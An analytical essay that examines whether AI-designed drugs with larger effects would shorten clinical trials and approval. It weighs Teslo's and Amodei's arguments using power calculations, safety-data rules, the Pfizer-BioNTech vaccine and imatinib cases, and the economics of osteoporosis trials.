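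Teslo's 10 percent success rate is a fair round number. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) cites an industry benchmark of about 10 percent, though it criticises earlier studies for covering short periods and for biases in how they combined the phases. *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reported that success rates across the industry were unchanged in 2025.

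The typical eight to ten years is the time for drugs that succeeded. Patients waiting for the first good treatment for a disease also wait through the failures. At Getz's success rates, researchers need an average of 5.6 Phase II trials and 1.7 Phase III trials for each drug that reaches an application. If they test candidates one at a time, and failed trials last as long as successful ones, those trials take about 24 years, at about 3.1 years for each Phase II trial and 3.8 for each Phase III. The successful drug's own trials account for about seven of those years.

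If better drug design doubled the Phase II success rate to 62 percent, the 24 years would fall to about 15, even if no trial became shorter. In practice, companies test many drugs at once and stop some failing trials early, so the real delay is smaller. But when each new candidate builds on the results of the last, as in Amodei's "few tries", failures add years. Teslo is right to separate success rate from duration, but a higher success rate can still bring an effective treatment sooner.

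### The limit on any speed-up

Suppose that someone finds a way to speed up some of the steps and leaves the rest alone. If those steps take up a fraction *f* of the total time, and they become *s* times as fast, then

new time = old time × [(1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*].

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a drug needs seven years and 40 percent of that time can be shortened, doubling the speed of that part reduces the total to 5.6 years, which is half of the possible savings. Making it ten times as fast reduces the total to 4.5 years. Even infinite speed leaves 4.2 years, because the other 60 percent has not changed.

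FDA review takes up about a tenth of a drug's development time, so an instant decision would save only about one year in ten. MDedge's *Expedited review programs not shortening drug development* describes research by Jonathan Darrow and colleagues, which found that review has become much faster since 1983, when it took more than three years, but that drugs did not get through development any sooner. The researchers add that development might have taken even longer without the FDA's faster programmes.

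Measured shares give a rough value for *f*. In 2024, gaps between trials and FDA review took about a quarter of IQVIA's 9.3 years. Start-up and data cleaning take about a fifth of a Phase III trial, and if the same holds for the other phases, they account for another 15 percent of the total. That makes *f* about 0.4. But some start-up work probably happens during the gaps, and if all of it does, *f* is about 0.3. Eliminating all these steps would leave between 5.6 and 6.5 years.

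Counting recruitment makes a bigger difference, raising *f* to between 0.6 and 0.67, so a drug would still need more than three years even if every patient were ready on the day a trial opened and all the other delays disappeared. Perrigo reported that Formation Bio, a startup, says it can save up to half of a trial's time without shortening the treatment period. In an average Phase III trial, saving half would require eliminating about nine-tenths of the time spent on trial start-up, recruitment and data cleaning.

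To get from 9.3 years to Amodei's one, *f* would have to be at least 0.89, even if the accelerated part took no time. Faster administration and recruitment cannot achieve that, so patients would have to spend much less time in trials, or sponsors would have to skip whole trials before approval. Amgen skipped one before approval with sotorasib, a lung cancer drug. It extended its first trial directly into Phase II, and the FDA approved the drug without waiting for the confirmatory trial, because tumours shrank in about 36 percent of patients. Sotorasib still took about 2.8 years, though it was one of the fastest drugs to reach approval in recent years.

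## Does a better drug need a shorter trial?

Amodei argues that trials of more effective drugs can be faster, because researchers need fewer patients to prove that the drugs work. But a trial with fewer patients can take just as long if researchers have to wait a year or more to see the outcome or side effects.

### Fewer patients

Patients differ even when they get the same treatment. Suppose researchers give a blood pressure drug to one group and a placebo to another group of equal size. Within each group, readings have a standard deviation of 15 points, which is roughly how far a typical patient is from the group's average. Statisticians divide the drug's effect by this spread and call the result *d*. A drug that lowers blood pressure by 3 points more than the placebo has a *d* of 3/15, or 0.2. If it lowers blood pressure by 12 points more, *d* is 0.8.

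A group's average varies less than a single reading does, because high and low readings partly cancel out. With *n* patients in each group, chance typically moves the difference between the two averages by √(2/*n*) standard deviations, an amount called the standard error. Researchers usually accept a 5 percent risk of finding a difference where there is none, so they need to observe a difference of at least 1.96 standard errors. To have a 90 percent chance of observing one that large, the true difference has to be another 1.28 standard errors bigger, or 3.24 in all. This gives

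*d* = 3.24 × √(2/*n*), and therefore *n* = 2 × 3.24²/*d*² ≈ 21/*d*².

The trial therefore needs about 525 patients per group if *d* is 0.2, but only 33 if *d* is 0.8. An effect four times as large needs a sixteenth of the patients. The *DELTA2 guidance on choosing the target difference* likewise states that halving the difference a trial should detect quadruples the number of patients. Accepting 80 percent power instead of 90 reduces the number by about a quarter. For a *d* of 0.5, the formula above gives 84 patients per group at 90 percent power, while Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, calculate 63 at 80 percent.

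Yes-or-no outcomes follow a similar rule. If half of patients respond to the old treatment and 65 percent to the new one, a trial with 90 percent power needs about 223 patients per group. If 90 percent respond to the new one, it needs 23 per group.

Amodei is therefore right that weak drugs lead to huge studies. But researchers have to choose the number of patients before they know how well the drug works. If a company plans for a *d* of 0.8 and the real figure is 0.4, its trial of 33 patients per group has a 37 percent chance of success. Naqvi and colleagues, writing about education research, warn that published effects tend to be too high, because small studies reach statistical significance mostly when they overestimate the effect. The same thing can happen when a company plans Phase III around a promising result from a small Phase II trial.

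A company with good reason to expect a large effect can risk a smaller trial, but if it is unsure, it has to recruit enough patients to detect a modest one. This weakens Teslo's claim that a trial's length has little to do with how confident the sponsor is in the drug.

The effect also depends on what the comparison group gets. In education, Naqvi and colleagues report typical effect sizes of 0.7 to 1.0 when researchers compare a course with no course, but often only 0.1 to 0.3 when they compare two active methods. In medicine, if the standard treatment works for 20 percent of patients, a trial with a handful of people in each group could show that a drug that works for 97 percent is better. If the standard treatment already works for 90 percent, a trial of the same new drug needs about 256 people per group. If AI produces excellent drugs, the first one for each disease may be easy to test,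 but its successors will be harder.

A smaller trial may also take just as long. The average Phase III trial has 737 patients at 106 sites and takes about 16 months to recruit them. If the drug's effect were twice as large, the sponsor would need only 184 patients. It could recruit them in about four months at all 106 sites, but if it used only 26 sites to save money, recruitment would still take 16 months.

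### Waiting for events

In an event-driven trial, researchers wait for a set number of events, such as deaths, infections or heart attacks. They measure the drug's effect as a hazard ratio (HR), the rate of these events among patients on the drug divided by the rate in the comparison group. An HR of 0.8 means the drug cuts the rate by a fifth, and an HR of 0.5 means the drug halves it.

Oncostat's *Sample Size computation methods for survival endpoints* derives the number of events from the same reasoning as before. For two groups of equal size, the standard error of the HR's natural logarithm is about 2/√*e*, where *e* is the number of events in both groups together. For 90 percent power, the true value has to be 3.24 standard errors from zero, so

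*e* = 4 × 3.24²/(ln HR)² ≈ 42/(ln HR)².

A trial needs about 844 events to detect an HR of 0.8, but only 88 to detect an HR of 0.5.

This formula doesn't include the number of patients or the length of the trial. Oncostat explains that recruitment, follow-up and the underlying rate of events determine how long it takes to collect the events, but not how many are needed. Suppose that 10,000 people take part and that 2 percent of those on a placebo have a heart attack each year. Ignoring recruitment and dropouts, the 844 heart attacks needed at an HR of 0.8 would take about 4.7 years to collect, while the 88 needed at an HR of 0.5 would take about seven months.

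The company could instead run a smaller trial. With about 1,250 people rather than 10,000, it would record the 88 heart attacks in the original 4.7 years, saving a great deal of money but no time. A larger effect reduces the total patient time a trial needs, and the company can use that reduction to enroll fewer patients or to finish earlier.

### Stopping early and faster review

A sponsor that underestimates a drug's effect can still have a shorter trial if it plans interim analyses, in which an independent committee looks at the results before the trial is over. The committee can recommend stopping because the drug is clearly working, clearly failing or doing harm.

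Each look at the data adds to the risk that an ineffective drug will appear to work by chance. If a committee looked five times and used the ordinary 5 percent threshold each time, the overall risk of a false positive would be about 14 percent. Statisticians therefore set a much stricter threshold for the early looks.

A very good drug can still meet the threshold for stopping early. Suppose a company expects a hazard ratio of 0.8 and plans for 844 events, but the drug halves the event rate. After 211 events, a quarter of the total, the expected result is about five standard errors from zero. The O'Brien-Fleming rule, which is widely used, requires about four at the first of four looks. The trial would have roughly an 84 percent chance of passing, in which case the company would not have to wait for the other 633 events.

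Three FDA programmes provide the faster handling that Teslo mentions in her footnote. Fast Track gives the sponsor more contact with the FDA and lets it submit its application in parts. Breakthrough Therapy offers closer guidance when early results in patients suggest that a drug is much better than existing treatments. Priority Review shortens the agency's decision target from ten months to six. Those four months are about 4 percent of a typical drug's 8.3 years, so stopping a trial early could save far more time than a faster review.

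Teslo is right that none of this is a general solution for today's drugs, because few of them work well enough, but Amodei's forecast is about drugs that would work well enough. If AI made drugs with very large effects common, trials would commonly stop early too, at least those that count events. Teslo needs to show that such drugs will stay rare, or that something else will keep their trials long.

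### What a large effect leaves in place

Some outcomes take a long time to appear, no matter how good the drug is. Suppose a company tests an Alzheimer's drug by measuring patients' memory after 18 months. Doubling the drug's effect would cut the number of patients needed by three-quarters, but each would still have to take the drug for 18 months.

Even here, a large effect could sometimes save time. In a disease that steadily gets worse, the gap between the two groups widens over time. After 18 months, a drug that slows the decline by a third produces a gap equal to six months of ordinary decline. A drug that stopped the decline completely would produce the same gap in six months. If it acted at once and regulators accepted the earlier measurement, the company could follow patients for a third as long.

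This doesn't work for a drug meant to prevent dementia in healthy people in their fifties, because for years hardly anyone in either group would become ill. Fracture trials are also slow because few participants break a bone in any one year.

Regulators also want to know whether the benefit lasts. A cancer may shrink and then become resistant to the drug, and a vaccine's protection may fade. Even a large effect in the first two months is weak evidence that the treatment will still work after a year.

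The hardest problem is safety, because a trial big enough to prove a large benefit may be too small to find a serious side effect. If a side effect occurs in a fraction *p* of patients, the chance that none of *n* patients has it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5 percent when *n* × *p* is about 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 3,000 people take a drug and none has the side effect, researchers can be 95 percent confident that the risk is no more than about 1 in 1,000.

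| Effect size (*d*) | Patients per group for 90% power | Highest risk still possible after no cases on the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 525 | 1 in 175 |
| 0.5 | 84 | 1 in 28 |
| 0.8 | 33 | 1 in 11 |

With 33 patients on the drug, researchers would have an 18 percent chance of seeing no cases of a side effect that kills one patient in twenty. People dying of cancer might accept that uncertainty, but someone with mild arthritis should not.

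An international guideline therefore sets a minimum amount of safety data for some drugs. *ICH E1 Population exposure*, published by the European Medicines Agency, covers drugs that patients take for more than six months for diseases that aren't life-threatening. Under the guideline, 300 to 600 patients should usually be enough to find delayed side effects that occur in about 0.5 to 5 percent of patients. Some patients have to take the drug for a year, because some serious harms may appear only after six months. The copy published by PMDA, Japan's drug regulator, gives 100 patients as an acceptable number for this group. If none of the 100 has a particular side effect, the risk over a year could still be as high as 3 percent, by the rule of three.

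Under this guideline, a long-term drug for a disease such as osteoporosis can't go from its first human test to approval in a year, because the required year of treatment leaves no time to prepare the trial, clean the data or review the application. Regulators could require a shorter treatment period, but they would then learn about some delayed harms only after doctors had begun prescribing the drug.

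### The COVID-19 vaccine

The Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine, one of those Amodei cites, was very effective, but its effectiveness explains less of the speed of its trial than he suggests.

The first participants joined in April 2020, according to the FDA's briefing for its outside advisers, *Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 Vaccine VRBPAC Briefing Document*. The main study began as a small trial to choose between two vaccines and several doses. The companies then expanded it into a combined Phase II and III trial instead of starting a new one. They also counted the 360 people in the Phase II part towards the Phase III results, so they avoided almost all of the 17 months that a drug programme typically spends between trials.

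The large part of the trial began on 27 July. BioPharma-Reporter's *Pfizer’s COVID-19 vaccine is ‘more than 90% effective’* (2020) reported that the trial had 43,538 participants by the time of the first results, and that 38,955 of them had received their second dose. The companies recruited about 290 people at each site, compared with about seven in an average Phase III trial.

Pfizer and BioNTech had originally planned a first look at the results after 32 infections. Medical experts disagreed about whether this was too early, and other vaccine makers planned to wait longer, according to Fortune (2020). The companies dropped that analysis after talking to the FDA (Pfizer and BioNTech, 2020). The new minimum was 62 infections, but by 4 November there were 94. Ten days later there were 170, enough for the final analysis. Of these, 8 were in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group, which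 meant that the vaccine was 95 percent effective.

Statistically, 32 infections would probably have been plenty. At 95 percent effectiveness, only one or two of them would be expected in the vaccine group. If the vaccine had prevented just 30 percent of infections, two or fewer of the 32 would occur in that group in about one in 90,000 trials. But the companies still could not have applied earlier, because they were waiting for safety data.

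The FDA wanted half of the participants to have at least two months of follow-up after their second dose, because harms from vaccines generally begin within six weeks and it wanted some assurance that protection would last longer than a few weeks. It also asked for well over 3,000 vaccinated people to have at least a month of safety follow-up. The companies applied on 20 November, and the FDA authorised the vaccine on 11 December, less than eight months after the first injection.

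The companies would have finished at about the same time if their vaccine had been 60 percent effective instead of 95 percent. The FDA required an estimated effectiveness of at least 50 percent, with a confidence interval entirely above 30 percent. The final analysis was planned for 164 infections, which would have given a 60 percent effective vaccine about a 90 percent chance of meeting that standard. The trial would have reached 164 infections slightly sooner, because more vaccinated people would have caught the virus. A vaccine close to 50 percent effective would probably have failed or needed a longer trial.

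The high infection rate saved much more time. If the virus had been ten times rarer, the same trial would have had about 17 infections by mid-November instead of 170. Governments also took on much of the financial risk. The United States agreed in July to pay $1.95 billion for the first 100 million doses if the vaccine succeeded, and Germany granted BioNTech up to €375 million. Fortune reported that when the results arrived, the companies expected to have 50 million doses in 2020.

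The trial was also about 60 times the size of an average Phase III trial. For a vaccine this effective, the formula for events gives about five infections, although it is only approximate for such an extreme effect. The companies recruited 44,000 people to get enough safety data for a product that governments would offer to healthy people, and to make infections accumulate quickly, which made the trial faster than a smaller one would have been.

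Even a trial of 44,000 people could not settle every question. Four people in the vaccine group developed Bell's palsy, a weakness of the face, and nobody in the placebo group did. If the vaccine had no effect on the condition, all four cases would still fall in the vaccine group one time in sixteen. The FDA concluded that four cases were no more than it would expect in the general population, but it could not learn much more from so few cases.

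The two months of follow-up were too short to show that protection would fade. Effectiveness was about 96 percent in the first two months after the second dose, but about 84 percent after four months. That was still well worth having, so knowing about the decline would hardly have changed the decision. A clean comparison was becoming harder by then because the companies had begun offering the vaccine to the placebo group in December. Only 6 percent of that group were followed for six months or more without knowing what they had received.

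The approval that Amodei puts at nine months was an emergency authorisation, and the vaccine was not officially approved until August 2021, 16 months after the first participants joined. He would have preferred two months, but that is too short to fit the three weeks between doses and the two months of follow-up. In a pandemic that had killed 1.5 million people by the end of November 2020, it might have been right to accept less safety data, but that would have meant taking more risk, even with a more effective vaccine.

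Amodei himself described a slower process in the interview with Patel, saying it took a year and a half to get the vaccine to everyone.

### Imatinib

Imatinib, a drug for chronic myeloid leukaemia, is a better example for Amodei. In this blood cancer, two chromosomes swap pieces, creating a faulty enzyme that makes white blood cells multiply. Imatinib blocks the enzyme.

Brian Druker, an oncologist in Oregon, and his colleagues began testing it in patients in June 1998. They started at 25 milligrams a day and gradually raised the dose to 1,000. Of the 54 patients with the early, chronic form of the disease who took at least 300 milligrams, 53 saw their blood counts return to normal, usually within four weeks. All of them had already tried interferon, the standard drug, but it hadn't worked or they couldn't tolerate it.

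The drug company Novartis then ran three Phase II trials with about 1,000 patients and no control groups. Nearly every patient's blood counts returned to normal, which does not happen by itself in this disease, so doctors could see that the drug worked without randomising anyone. Novartis applied for approval at the end of February 2001, and the FDA granted accelerated approval on 10 May, before the Phase III trial had reported. It based the decision on blood and chromosome tests instead of survival. The whole process took 35 months.

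In the Phase III trial, 1,106 newly diagnosed patients took either imatinib or a combination of interferon and a chemotherapy drug. After 18 months, an estimated 76 percent of the imatinib group had no sign of the abnormal chromosome in bone marrow tests, compared with 14.5 percent of the other group. By the formula for yes-or-no outcomes, about nine patients per group would have been enough to detect this difference, though the formula is crude for groups this small.

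In the imatinib group, 96.7 percent of patients had avoided progressing to the advanced form of the disease, compared with 91.5 percent in the comparison group. Detecting that difference takes about 427 patients per group. Over the same 18 months, imatinib had a very large effect on one outcome and a much smaller effect on this one, because few patients in either group had yet become seriously worse.

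Measuring long-term survival took much longer. Researchers reported in 2017 that about 83 percent of the patients who had started on imatinib were alive after ten years. They could not cleanly compare this with survival on interferon, because about two-thirds of the patients who had started on interferon had switched to imatinib.

Imatinib's effect was large enough that it didn't need a Phase III result before approval, which was probably the largest time saving available. It still took almost three years, slightly longer than the lung cancer drug sotorasib, which worked in a much smaller share of patients, though two drugs can't establish a minimum. Part of imatinib's time was spent finding the right dose, because Druker's team had to start with doses too low to help most patients. Better predictions might shorten that work, but the time would be saved by knowing more about the drug, not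 by making a better one.

### How much time a larger effect could save

The average Phase III trial takes about 45 months from final protocol to clean data. If the drug's effect were twice as large, the time saved would depend on why the researchers follow patients after recruitment ends. In some trials, researchers have to follow every patient for a fixed period, but in an event-driven trial they can stop as soon as enough events have occurred.

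| Step | Average trial | Double effect, fixed follow-up | Double effect, event-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 7 months | 7 months | 7 months |
| Recruitment | 16 months | 4 months | 15 months |
| Follow-up after recruitment | 20 months | 20 months | None |
| Data cleaning | 2 months | 2 months | 2 months |
| Total | 45 months | 33 months | 24 months |

These rough estimates assume that the sponsor keeps recruiting at the same pace and uses the larger effect to save time instead of money. For the event-driven trial, doubling the effect means doubling ln HR, for example by lowering the HR from 0.8 to 0.64. The researchers then need a quarter as many events, which takes about a quarter as much patient time. They reach that total after about 15 months and can stop then. In practice they would need slightly longer, because a better drug prevents some of the events they are waiting for.

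Amodei's claim that weak drugs cause "a lot" of the slowness therefore holds. Doubling a drug's effect could shorten an average Phase III trial by about a quarter if follow-up is fixed, and by nearly half if the trial is event-driven. These savings wouldn't require any rule changes, so Teslo is wrong that timelines won't shrink until reformers remove the operational and regulatory bottlenecks.

Teslo is right that much of the time would remain. Even if a drug's effect were so large that recruitment took no time, start-up and data cleaning would still take nine months. For a long-term drug under ICH E1, the year of treatment would bring the total to 21 months, not counting earlier trials or the FDA's review. Amodei's figure of one year from start to finish is plausible for a vaccine in an epidemic, or for a drug that cures a deadly infection within days. For most chronic diseases, finishing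 in a year would require regulators to accept less evidence about safety and lasting benefit, however well the drug worked.

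## Why do promising drugs go untested when trials are long?

A long trial delays a drug and can keep a company from testing it at all. Teslo's example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, mostly in women after menopause. She writes that researchers can predict unusually well which osteoporosis drugs will work, but that companies have almost stopped developing them because it costs too much to prove that a drug prevents fractures. If she is right, even if an AI became very good at designing drugs, many of its best ideas could still go untested.

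### The osteoporosis case

Teslo took many of her figures from *Proxy Praxis*, her own case study for the Institute for Progress (IFP). More than 10 million Americans have osteoporosis, and about a quarter of people who break a hip die within a year. Yet fewer than 15 percent of patients who have had a fracture receive treatment.

Before giving an osteoporosis drug to people, researchers test it in rats whose ovaries they have removed, because these rats lose bone much as women do after menopause. Hadjiargyrou, Hildreth and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientific Case for Animal Models*, credit animal research with the discovery of several osteoporosis drugs that doctors now prescribe, but they warn that results in animals may not translate exactly to people. Teslo says 83.7 percent of Phase III osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8 percent for all diseases, because results in rats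 are such a good guide to results in people.

The average may be out of date. Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024) warned that companies might not keep investing if Phase III success rates were below 50 percent. The osteoporosis figure is close to the 83 percent from the data company GlobalData, which Pharmaceutical Technology (2024) quoted in an article about a copy of the drug denosumab. Copies of proven drugs should rarely fail, and their trials can be small (one in the EU Clinical Trials Register had 504 women). If GlobalData's benchmark includes copies, it overstates a new drug's chances. A high success rate could also have a reason other than the rat, since by Phase III companies have usually seen what the drug does to patients' bones.

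Teslo says Phase III trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people and follow them for three to five years, but that enrolment range describes the largest recent trials better than typical ones. Merck tested odanacatib in more than 16,000 women, which matches the upper figure. Romosozumab, which the FDA approved in 2019, had just over 11,000 participants across its two main trials. The meta-analysis *Relationship between Change in Bone Mineral Density of Lumbar Spine and Risk* covers 20 older placebo-controlled trials with between 380 and 9,345 participants each, averaging about 3,700.

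The trials have grown partly because effective drugs now exist, which makes it hard to justify giving a placebo to people who are likely to break a bone. Sponsors instead recruit people at lower risk, so they need more of them. This explanation comes from researchers who were asking the FDA to accept bone density as an endpoint. They call trials as large as odanacatib's "no longer financially or logistically feasible" in the FDA's *Legacy Biomarker Qualification Project Status Update*, though they had an interest in saying so.

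The cost of $500 million to $1 billion also comes from IFP, which does not break it down. It works out at $50,000 to $62,500 per participant. Odanacatib's development took 12 years and cost about $1.6 billion in today's money. The drug prevented fractures, but Merck abandoned it after a later analysis showed it raised the risk of stroke. The biology did fail in the most expensive example from Teslo's field, although she writes that investment slowed "not because the biology failed".

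Her count of two drugs left in "late-stage" development is generous in that IFP lists one of them, Angitia's AGA2118, as being in Phase II. The other is Entera Bio's EB613, a pill that builds bone. Two Pharmaceutical Technology articles give much higher counts from GlobalData, one of over 50 active drugs for postmenopausal osteoporosis and the other of over 170 for osteoporosis of all kinds. Those totals aren't limited to late-stage trials, and GlobalData also tracks copies of existing drugs. In 2016, *Medicines In Development For Osteoporosis*, from the American drug industry's trade association, PhRMA, listed nine medicines, so the field was already small.

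Even with these corrections, Teslo has a strong point about success rates. At a success rate of 57.8 percent, a company needs an average of 1.7 Phase III trials for each success, and at 83.7 percent it needs 1.2. The higher rate would therefore justify paying about 45 percent more for each trial, but a trial of 10,000 to 16,000 people is 14 to 22 times as large as the average Phase III trial.

### How many patients a fracture trial needs

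By the event-count formula, a trial needs about 844 fractures to detect a drug that cuts the fracture rate by a fifth, but only 88 to detect one that halves it. Suppose 4 percent of untreated patients have a fracture each year. Over three years, about 12 percent of the placebo group will have one. If the drug cuts the rate by a fifth, 9.6 percent of the treated group will have one, or 10.8 percent of all patients in the trial. The company then needs 844/0.108, or about 7,800 patients. If the drug halves the rate, 9 percent of all patients will have a fracture, and the company needs about 980 patients.

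*The relationship between baseline bone mineral density and fracture incidence* (Schini, Lui and colleagues, 2025) pools the placebo groups of 25 osteoporosis trials. The 46,666 participants were nearly all women, and their average age was 70. Dividing the number of people who had a fracture by the participants' combined 143,490 years of follow-up gives the fracture rates in this table. The patient numbers assume a three-year trial.

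| Fractures the trial counts | Yearly rate without treatment | Patients if the drug cuts the rate by a fifth | Patients if the drug halves the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, including spinal fractures found only by X-ray | 4.5% | 7,000 | 870 |
| Only those that doctors diagnose in the ordinary way | 3.1% | 10,100 | 1,260 |
| Hip fractures | 0.42% | 74,000 | 9,300 |

The paper's abstract gives a longer total follow-up, 250,662 years. Using it would lower all three rates by about 43 percent and make the trials correspondingly larger. The shorter total fits the fracture counts better because both cover only people whose bone density researchers had measured.

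An assumed rate of 4 percent is therefore reasonable if researchers X-ray everyone's spine, but too high if they count only fractures that come to a doctor's attention. In that case, a trial of a drug that prevents a fifth of fractures needs 10,100 patients, which is at the bottom of Teslo's range. At $50,000 per patient, it would cost about $505 million. Odanacatib's trial, which followed 16,000 people for five years, was about the right size to detect a drug that prevents a third of hip fractures.

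A trial of a drug that halves the rate needs an eighth as many patients. It would cost about $63 million if costs fell in proportion, but some costs, such as designing the trial, would stay the same. Amodei's point about weak drugs therefore applies to money as well as time. The high cost that Teslo attributes to the disease also depends on how well the drug works.

However, a new drug may have to beat an old one. If the comparison group takes a drug that already halves the fracture rate, there are half as many fractures to count, so the trial needs twice as many patients. It would take about 20,000 people to show that the new drug prevents a fifth of the remaining fractures, and about 2,500 to show that it prevents half of them. Mary Bouxsein, a Harvard professor of orthopaedic surgery, warned in 2008 that partly effective treatments were making new ones harder to test, according to IFP.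 *Recent Clinical Trials in Osteoporosis* found that 100 of 215 trials registered between 2007 and 2010 included a group on an active treatment.

Recruiting people at lower risk has a similar effect. In the data from Schini and colleagues, the 20% of participants with the lowest hip bone density had 2.4 times as many diagnosed fractures as the 20% with the highest, and about ten times as many hip fractures.

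A small trial would also miss more side effects. With 1,260 participants, only 630 would take the new drug. Some 70-year-old women have strokes without the drug, so researchers could easily attribute a few extra strokes to chance. A company might save hundreds of millions of dollars by running a smaller trial and then sell a drug with the same flaw as odanacatib.

### Cheap old drugs and disappointing new ones

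Companies might have little interest in osteoporosis even if trials were cheap. *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, by Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, describes a hypothesis that good laboratory models eventually fall out of use. Researchers use them to find good drugs, the patents expire, and any new drug then has to compete with cheap generics that work well. Models that predict badly stay in use for decades because nobody has found a drug good enough to end the search.

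Their example is stomach acid. Researchers had good models of how the stomach produces it, and used them to find safe and effective drugs that are now generic. Ulcers usually heal within weeks, so long trials can't be what discouraged further research. Osteoporosis is similar. The rat is a good model of the disease, and alendronate, which the FDA approved in the 1990s, is now a cheap generic. Scannell and colleagues can therefore use good models and generics, without long trials, to explain the high success rates and low investment that Teslo describes. They cite an analysis of 15,000 pairings of drug mechanisms and diseases, which found very high success rates for one class of stomach-acid drug and very low ones in cancer. The analysis supports their point about good and bad models, but it doesn't show that generics drove investors away.

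The hypothesis would also apply to drugs designed by AI. If AI becomes excellent at finding drugs, it may produce one or two very good ones for a disease and leave little reason to pay for a third. Patients would still be better off than with no good drug, and the lack of a third would not be a failure of the trial system.

Sales of recent drugs have not been encouraging either. Few patients take romosozumab, which IFP attributes to its price, the need for injections and a warning about heart risks. Doctors are less likely to prescribe the most effective osteoporosis drugs than older, weaker ones, mostly because of safety and convenience. IFP regards the low treatment rate as a sign of unmet need, but an investor could equally conclude that a new drug would not sell.

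*Rethinking the Appraisal and Approval of Drugs for Fracture Prevention* argues that the effectiveness of existing drugs is still uncertain after decades of use, while their harms have become clearer. The drugs do reduce spinal fractures, including ones that show up only on X-rays, but the article finds much weaker evidence for some of them on hip fractures. It warns that without large, long trials, doctors may take 30 years to discover that a drug has no net benefit, as they did with hormone replacement therapy. On this view, patients need the evidence from the long trials whose expense Teslo wants to avoid.

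The best evidence for Teslo's explanation comes from people who develop drugs or advise investors. Miranda Toledano, who runs the company developing EB613, told IFP that a small company like hers could not afford a Phase III trial that counted fractures. Alan Ezekowitz, who advises a venture capital firm, said the cost of such trials made many promising targets for new osteoporosis drugs unattractive to investors. Both know the business, but they would also benefit from cheaper trials.

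These explanations overlap, since old drugs reduce the profits from a new one and make its trial larger. The next few years should help show which matters more. In December 2025, two months before Teslo's essay, the FDA accepted hip bone density as an alternative to counting fractures in osteoporosis trials. If the cost of trials was the main obstacle, companies should soon start testing many more osteoporosis drugs. If they don't, cheap generics and weak sales probably matter more than Teslo thinks.

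### Evidence from cancer research

For broader evidence, Teslo relies on *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, a 2015 study by the economists Budish, Roin and Williams that uses cancer trials to examine whether companies avoid drugs that take a long time to test. Cancer suits this question because its trials vary so much in length. If patients have only months to live, researchers soon learn whether a drug prolongs their lives. Trials in people with early cancer take longer, and trials of drugs to prevent cancer take longer still.

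The economists suggest two reasons why companies might prefer quick projects. Managers and investors may be too impatient. Patents also favour speed, as *Do fixed patent terms distort innovation?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2013), an earlier draft of their paper, explained. An American patent lasts 20 years, but a company usually files for it when it discovers the drug, not when it starts selling it. Suppose a company files three years before its first human trial and then takes the typical 8.3 years to win approval. It has 8.7 years left to sell the drug without competition. Saving one year of trials would give it 9.7 years, about 11 percent more. American law can restore some of the lost time, so the real gain is often smaller.

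Budish and colleagues found that private investment was skewed towards projects with shorter trials. The reason could be that cancers requiring long trials are scientifically harder, so they also looked at cancers where surrogate endpoints let companies finish trials without waiting for deaths. The FDA relied on surrogate endpoints in 92 percent of approvals for blood cancers, compared with 53 percent for solid tumours, according to IFP. Blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private research investment. The economists estimated that bringing a treatment to market one year sooner would raise investment by between 7 and 23 percent.

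This comparison is observational, and blood cancers differ from solid tumours in other ways. Doctors can sample them with a needle, and some have a simple cause, such as the single faulty enzyme that imatinib blocks. These differences could attract companies and also make good surrogate endpoints easier to find. Long trials usually cost more, so it's hard to tell from the comparison whether companies are avoiding the delay or the expense.

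Williams told Drug Discovery News that the public sector was more willing than companies to invest in long-term projects. If companies avoided slow cancers only because the science was hopeless, public funders should avoid them too. But governments may deliberately fund what companies neglect, so this evidence isn't conclusive either.

The economists' data, which came from PDQ, a trial database connected with the US National Cancer Institute, have also drawn criticism. According to *Biases in Characterization of Oncology Trials for Policy Decisions*, in Applied Clinical Trials, PDQ holds only a non-random subset of the trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the main American register, which had 14,476 industry-sponsored cancer trials between 1999 and 2016. Missing trials would distort the economists' main result only if they were more common for some kinds of cancer than for others, which is possible.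 Teslo's later evidence, from IFP's interviews, supports the result in osteoporosis but doesn't give a new estimate of its size.

If the estimate is right, the effect of trial length on investment is too small to explain the state of osteoporosis research. Cutting a five-year trial to two years would raise investment by between 23 and 86 percent if the yearly effect compounds. That would increase the number of drugs in development from two to at most four. Having fewer patients would bring additional savings, but a shorter wait alone would not revive the field.

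### Where better drugs would go

Teslo predicts that if AI produces better drugs while trials stay slow, investors will favour diseases where results come quickly. She thinks cancer would probably benefit, although its individual trials are slow, and ageing would lose out most. The economists' findings suggest that, within cancer, investors would also favour drugs for advanced disease over prevention.

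Cheaper discovery could make the imbalance worse. Suppose any drug costs $100 million to discover, and testing it costs another $100 million if results come quickly or $700 million if they come slowly. The slow drug costs four times as much in total ($800 million against $200 million). If AI cuts the cost of discovery to $10 million, the slow drug costs more than six times as much ($710 million against $110 million). Companies may develop more of both kinds because both are cheaper, but the quick drug's total cost falls by 45 percent and the slow drug's by only 11 percent.

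Drugs with larger effects would have the opposite influence, because they would save the most money where trials are now largest. A drug that halves fractures could be affordable to test even when one that prevents a fifth of them is not. Teslo's prediction is therefore most convincing for AI that finds ordinary drugs more cheaply. It is less convincing for the much more powerful AI that Amodei has in mind, provided that the drugs this AI finds are also much better than existing ones.

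Even for ageing, the length of a trial depends on the drug. Suppose a company tests one in people aged about 70, of whom roughly 2 percent die each year. To detect a 10 percent fall in the death rate, the trial would need about 3,800 deaths, which would mean following 40,000 people for five years. That is nearly as many people as in Pfizer's vaccine trial, and at $50,000 each, the trial would cost $2 billion. If the drug halved the death rate, about 1,200 people would be enough. The decades of follow-up that Teslo describes would be necessary if people started taking the drug in middle age, or if its benefits built up slowly.

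Teslo concludes that large trials must become faster before AI can deliver an abundance of treatments. Governments could also make slow trials more worthwhile for companies. Besides surrogate endpoints, Budish and colleagues consider research subsidies for neglected projects and changes to patents. If a patent ran from the day a drug went on sale, for example, a long trial would not use up any of its term. Companies would then have more reason to start long trials, though patients would still wait years for the results.

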